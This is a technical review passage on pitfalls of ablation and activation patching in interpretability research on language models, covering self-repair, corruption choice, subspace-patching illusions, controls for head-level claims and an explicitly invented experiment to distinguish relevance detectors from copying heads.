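Most of the evidence that a head copies, recalls a fact or registers relevance comes from ablation and patching. Both methods change one internal value and run the rest of the model with it, which creates combinations of values that may never occur with real text. They can therefore miss an important component, or make one that normally does nothing appear to control the output.

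### Removing a head rescales everything else

Before a model applies its last matrix, it divides the final state by a number *S* that grows with the length of the state vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, *S*′, and the contributions of all the other components grow. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) derive the effect on a token's logit when nothing else in the model reacts:

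$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

Here Δ*d* is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose a token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The ablation understates the head's contribution by more than half, although no other component's output has changed.

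Rushing and Nanda measured *S* for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens that the head supported most. *S* fell on all of these tokens when they zeroed the head, on 98.75% when they replaced its output with its average, and on 90.66% when they replaced its output with that from another text. For another head in that layer, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Only the normalisation comes after these heads in this model, so it must have caused the rise.

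Across several models, they estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat this figure as rough. They suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding *S* at its original value. Measuring the difference between two logits also reduces the effect of rescaling. If "Milan" leads "Stockholm" by 2 points, the same rescaling adds only 0.04 to the lead, compared with 0.30 to the single logit of 15.

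### When other components compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, when an earlier attention layer was ablated, a later one contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

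The ablation also changed the output of MLPs in later layers, which lowered the logit of the predicted token less than they had before. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

When a head is ablated, later components can react in ways that make the logit fall less. If another head takes over its role, the ablation underestimates what the ablated head was doing. But if an MLP stops subtracting from the logit, as suppression heads do when the copying they respond to is gone, nothing has replaced the ablated head, and the smaller fall is its net effect.

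Rushing and Nanda found compensation for single heads on ordinary text too. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta d$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varies greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeds the head's own contribution, in which case the model predicts better without the head. An experimenter therefore can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a fixed factor.

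It is not clear why models compensate. McGrath and colleagues' model did so even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and could have led to this behavior. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work on the same unfinished task, each improving the current guess. On this view, a later head copies when an early copying head is missing because the copying has not yet been done. In support of this, they gave the backup heads in GPT-2 small the input that the usual name-copying heads receive, and the backup heads began to copy names.

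A small ablation effect can mean either that a component doesn't matter or that other components compensated for its removal. Liu and colleagues attributed the weak effect of removing 20 heads at the passage to compensation, but the result would be the same if those heads didn't matter. If other components did compensate, removing larger groups of heads like these should eventually harm the relevance judgements more than removing equally many random heads. An experimenter can also compare the direct contributions of later components before and after the ablation, as McGrath and colleagues did, to see whether any changed.

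Both studies of compensation measured direct contributions to the logits, which a relevance head may not make if it works by signalling to copying heads. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether models also replace lost internal signals of this kind. Rushing and Nanda note informally that models do not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads and previous-token heads.

When a head is ablated, other components usually compensate only partly for its loss, so ablation can still identify the most important heads. Its results are more likely to be wrong for heads of borderline importance, which may include many of those that researchers have linked to detecting relevance.

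### Noise and swapped words point to different heads

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". They either added noise to the second "John" or replaced it with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct completion.

In the original sentences, the heads that copy the answer gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. After the swap, they behaved normally, but with the two names exchanged. After the noise, they gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. The noise removed the information about which name to copy, but it also disturbed the copying heads.

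The result of patching depended on whether the input was changed by a swap or by noise. The outputs of four earlier heads determine which name the copying heads avoid. Restoring these outputs fully recovered the answer after a swap, with a normalised effect of 1.04, but the effect was only 0.49 after noise. A relevance signal that directs copying heads would act at the same point as these four heads, so an experiment that uses noise could underestimate it. The second ATLAS experiment has this weakness because it added noise to the subject or the relation.

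Adding noise to the embeddings can reverse the sign of a component's measured effect. One early head in GPT-2 small helps with the task by detecting that a name has occurred twice, but in the runs with noise it appeared to harm performance, probably because it reads the damaged embedding directly.

The results also depend on which word is corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they missed most of the three main name-copying heads. When they changed both names in the first clause, almost every version of the method found all three. Corrupting the second "John" traces the information about which name is repeated, whereas changing the names in the first clause traces the word to be copied.

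Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence in the search model TAS-B. They identified four heads when they added a query word to a document, but none when they replaced every occurrence of a query word with filler. They suggest this is because the four heads only strengthen an existing match. They limited their experiment to the 100 queries whose scores changed most after the edit, since adding a word like "the" would hardly affect the score. This makes heads easier to find, but it means the result applies mainly to words that strongly affect the score.

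The choice of output measure can also cause a test to miss heads that suppress copying. After Zhang and Nanda's swap, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so a head that suppresses it could lower that average by no more than that. They missed L11H10, one of the two suppression heads in GPT-2 small, when they measured probability, but found both heads when they measured logit differences.

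Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words where possible, measuring the effect by logit difference, and trying several choices of which word to corrupt. If a head is found with only one of these choices, the finding may still be real, but researchers should specify what information the corruption removed when they make a claim about the head.

### Patching a direction can open an unused route

Researchers who suspect that a model represents relevance along a single direction often patch only that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can change the output through a route the model does not normally use.

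Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

$$y = 0\times h_1 + 2\times h_2 + 1\times h_3 = x$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

When we run the network on the input 1, the state is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. We then patch in the value from the input 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The difference between the two inputs along this direction adds 2 to each of those units, so the patched state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now behaves as if it had received the input 5, although the patch did not change the third unit, which normally carries the input. This happens because the direction combines a unit that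 varies with the input, the first, with one that affects the output, the second.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to the task with Mary and John. Makelov's team trained a direction in that MLP's hidden units so that patching it would make the model output the wrong name, and trained another in the residual stream for comparison. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed. A patch that removes 100% leaves an average preference of zero.

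| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

A direction with a much larger effect than the component that contains it is a warning sign. The MLP's hidden state has 3,072 numbers and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state cannot affect the output. For the check in the third row, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the trained direction that lies in those dimensions, and most of the effect disappeared. A similar check on the direction in the residual stream left an effect of 127.5%, so they consider that direction genuine.

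Whether the effect in the MLP is an illusion depends partly on how one describes the layer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates of the three-unit network could make the misleading direction the one that carries the input. One could also describe a layer as having two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues doubt this explanation for real models, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then need such a pair.

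These results bear on two directions used to control copying. Minder and colleagues found a direction that switches a model between relying on the passage and relying on its memory. It acts on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think illusions are less likely. Farahani and colleagues added a vector in T5Gemma that is the average difference between states in irrelevant and relevant sentences. A direction whose value is the same in both kinds of sentence contributes nothing to this difference, so the vector should not contain the kind of unused route in the example. But they multiplied the vector by 30 to prevent copying, which could make even a small contribution of this kind matter.

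### Controls for a claim about a head

Removing any large group of heads will change a model's answers, so the selected heads need a comparison group from the same layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zheng and Shi compared zeroing their 80 shared entrainment heads with zeroing 80 random heads from anywhere in the model and 80 random heads from the same layers. Recovery was 1.464 for the shared heads, −0.091 for random heads from anywhere and −0.321 for those from the same layers. Zeroing random heads made the distraction worse, so general damage can't explain why zeroing the shared heads reduced it.

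The difference between the two comparison groups suggests that some layers are more sensitive than others. Liu and colleagues compared their relevance heads with five random sets of 80 heads drawn from the whole model, which is a weaker control if the relevance heads are in especially sensitive layers.

As another check, Zheng and Shi used a gentler test that replaced head outputs instead of zeroing them. Replacing the shared heads' outputs raised the correct answer's logit and lowered the distracting word's. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers lowered the correct answer's logit. Heads that their searches rarely selected recovered 6.5% of the lost margin, about a tenth of what the shared heads recovered.

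Attention heads can't be tested fairly on the same questions used to choose them, because some heads will look important by chance. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. If all the effects were normally distributed noise, about 47 of 1,024 heads would pass.

New questions in the same wording are a fairly easy test. Zheng and Shi also tested the heads on a different sentence template from the one they had used to find them. For statements about kinds of things, such as "The sparrow is a kind of bird", recovery fell from 1.721 to 0.968. For statements about parts and wholes, it fell only from 0.801 to 0.690. So some of the effect depended on the wording, especially in statements about kinds.

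Repeating an experiment in a second model helps show whether a finding depends on one training run. Head numbers don't correspond between model families, so researchers have to repeat the search and compare the pattern of results. Zheng and Shi did this in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On average, the shared set had about 41 heads in common with the set for each family of relations in Mistral (six expected by chance) and about 46 in Qwen (eight expected by chance).

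Researchers also need to measure how much an intervention reduces the model's ability to use helpful passages. Removing all copying would make a model resistant to irrelevant text but useless for retrieval. The best test uses passages that contain an answer the model can't recall, because a model that knows the answer could answer correctly without using the passage. The loss can be large, as it was when Kukreja and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of the middle layers.

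A head can pass all these tests and still be only one part of the process. Liu and colleagues, for example, do not claim that the heads they removed are enough to judge relevance. Chen and colleagues tested their four heads in TAS-B by patching and by ablation. Ablating the heads lowered performance considerably.

### Separating a relevance detector from a copying head

Removing either a relevance detector or a copying head can reduce copying, so a reduction alone doesn't show which one the experimenter has found. An experiment could tell them apart by independently varying whether the passage is relevant to the question and which city it names.

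Farahani and Johansson changed the answer in a passage that stayed on topic, while Farahani and colleagues changed the text around a false answer but not the answer itself. Neither study crossed the two changes in one patching experiment. The design below and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

The question is always "What is the capital of Sweden?", and the passage reads "The capital of [country] is [city]." The country is Sweden or Peru, and the city is Milan or Lisbon. Both cities are wrong for both countries, so memory should favour neither of them much. The experimenter measures

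$$Z = \text{logit}(\text{Milan}) - \text{logit}(\text{Lisbon})$$

Before any patching, the invented values of *Z* are:

| Passage about | City named: Milan | City named: Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | +6 | −6 |
| Peru | +1 | −1 |

The sign of *Z* shows which city the model copies, and its size shows how strongly. A real model might have a slight bias toward "Milan" regardless of the passage, which would shift all four values. Taking half the difference between the two cells in each row removes that shift and gives a copying strength of 6 for Sweden and 1 for Peru.

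If the two rows had equal strengths, copying would not depend on the country, and this part of relevance would have no effect to explain. Unequal rows show that copying depends on the match between question and passage, but not which component is responsible. To find out, the experimenter runs the model on the passage that names Milan as the capital of Sweden, where *Z* is +6. The experimenter then replaces one component's output with its output from each of the other runs. The table shows the invented results for three kinds of component:

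| Output taken from the run with | Relevance detector | Copying head whose output a later component adjusts | Copying head that itself reads more from a matching passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru and Milan | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| Sweden and Lisbon | +6 | −6 | −6 |
| Peru and Lisbon | +1 | −6 | −1 |

Patching the detector changes how strongly the model copies, but the model still copies Milan. Patching either copying head with an output from a Lisbon run makes the model copy Lisbon. Patching the head in the last column also changes how strongly the model copies, because that head's attention depends on how well the passage matches the question. The attention formula allows this soft check. Testing only with the Peru and Milan run would make this head look like a detector.

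To separate the two functions of such a head, an experimenter could hold its attention weights fixed and replace only the value it reads. This should change which city the head copies. Patching only its query should change how strongly it copies. If path patching then traces the change in the query to an earlier component whose output is the same for both cities, that component is a candidate for a separate relevance detector.

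General damage could also reduce *Z* from +6 to +1, so the experimenter needs to patch in the other direction, inserting the component's output from a run about Sweden into a run about Peru. If the component is a detector, this should raise *Z* from +1 towards +6 when the passage names Milan and lower it from −1 towards −6 when it names Lisbon. Damage is very unlikely to strengthen copying of whichever city the passage names.

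Different results would count against each hypothesis:

- **The component is a relevance detector:** the output from a Lisbon run makes the model copy Lisbon, or the patch changes the strength of copying for only one of the cities.
- **The component is a copying head:** exchanging its outputs between the Milan and Lisbon runs leaves *Z* unchanged.
- **Copying and memory merely compete:** one component strengthens or weakens copying of both cities, in both directions of patching, without changing which city the model copies.
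- **A separate relevance check exists:** copying is equally strong for both countries, or only the copying heads themselves change its strength.

Testing the last of these would require patching groups of components as well as single ones, because a second detector could compensate when only one is patched.

Changing the country tests only whether the passage is about the right subject. A component that looks for the word "Sweden" would behave like the detector in the table. Testing the component on passages like "Milan became well-known in Sweden since 1634", which ATLAS copied from, would help rule this out. If the component's output led to full copying from these passages too, it would be detecting the subject's name rather than whether the passage contains an answer.

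The experimenter should also record the logit of "Stockholm", which *Z* does not include. If weakening the relevance signal reduces copying but leaves the logit of "Stockholm" unchanged, the signal affects only copying. If that logit rises, the component may be switching the model from the passage to its memory, like the direction that Minder and colleagues found.
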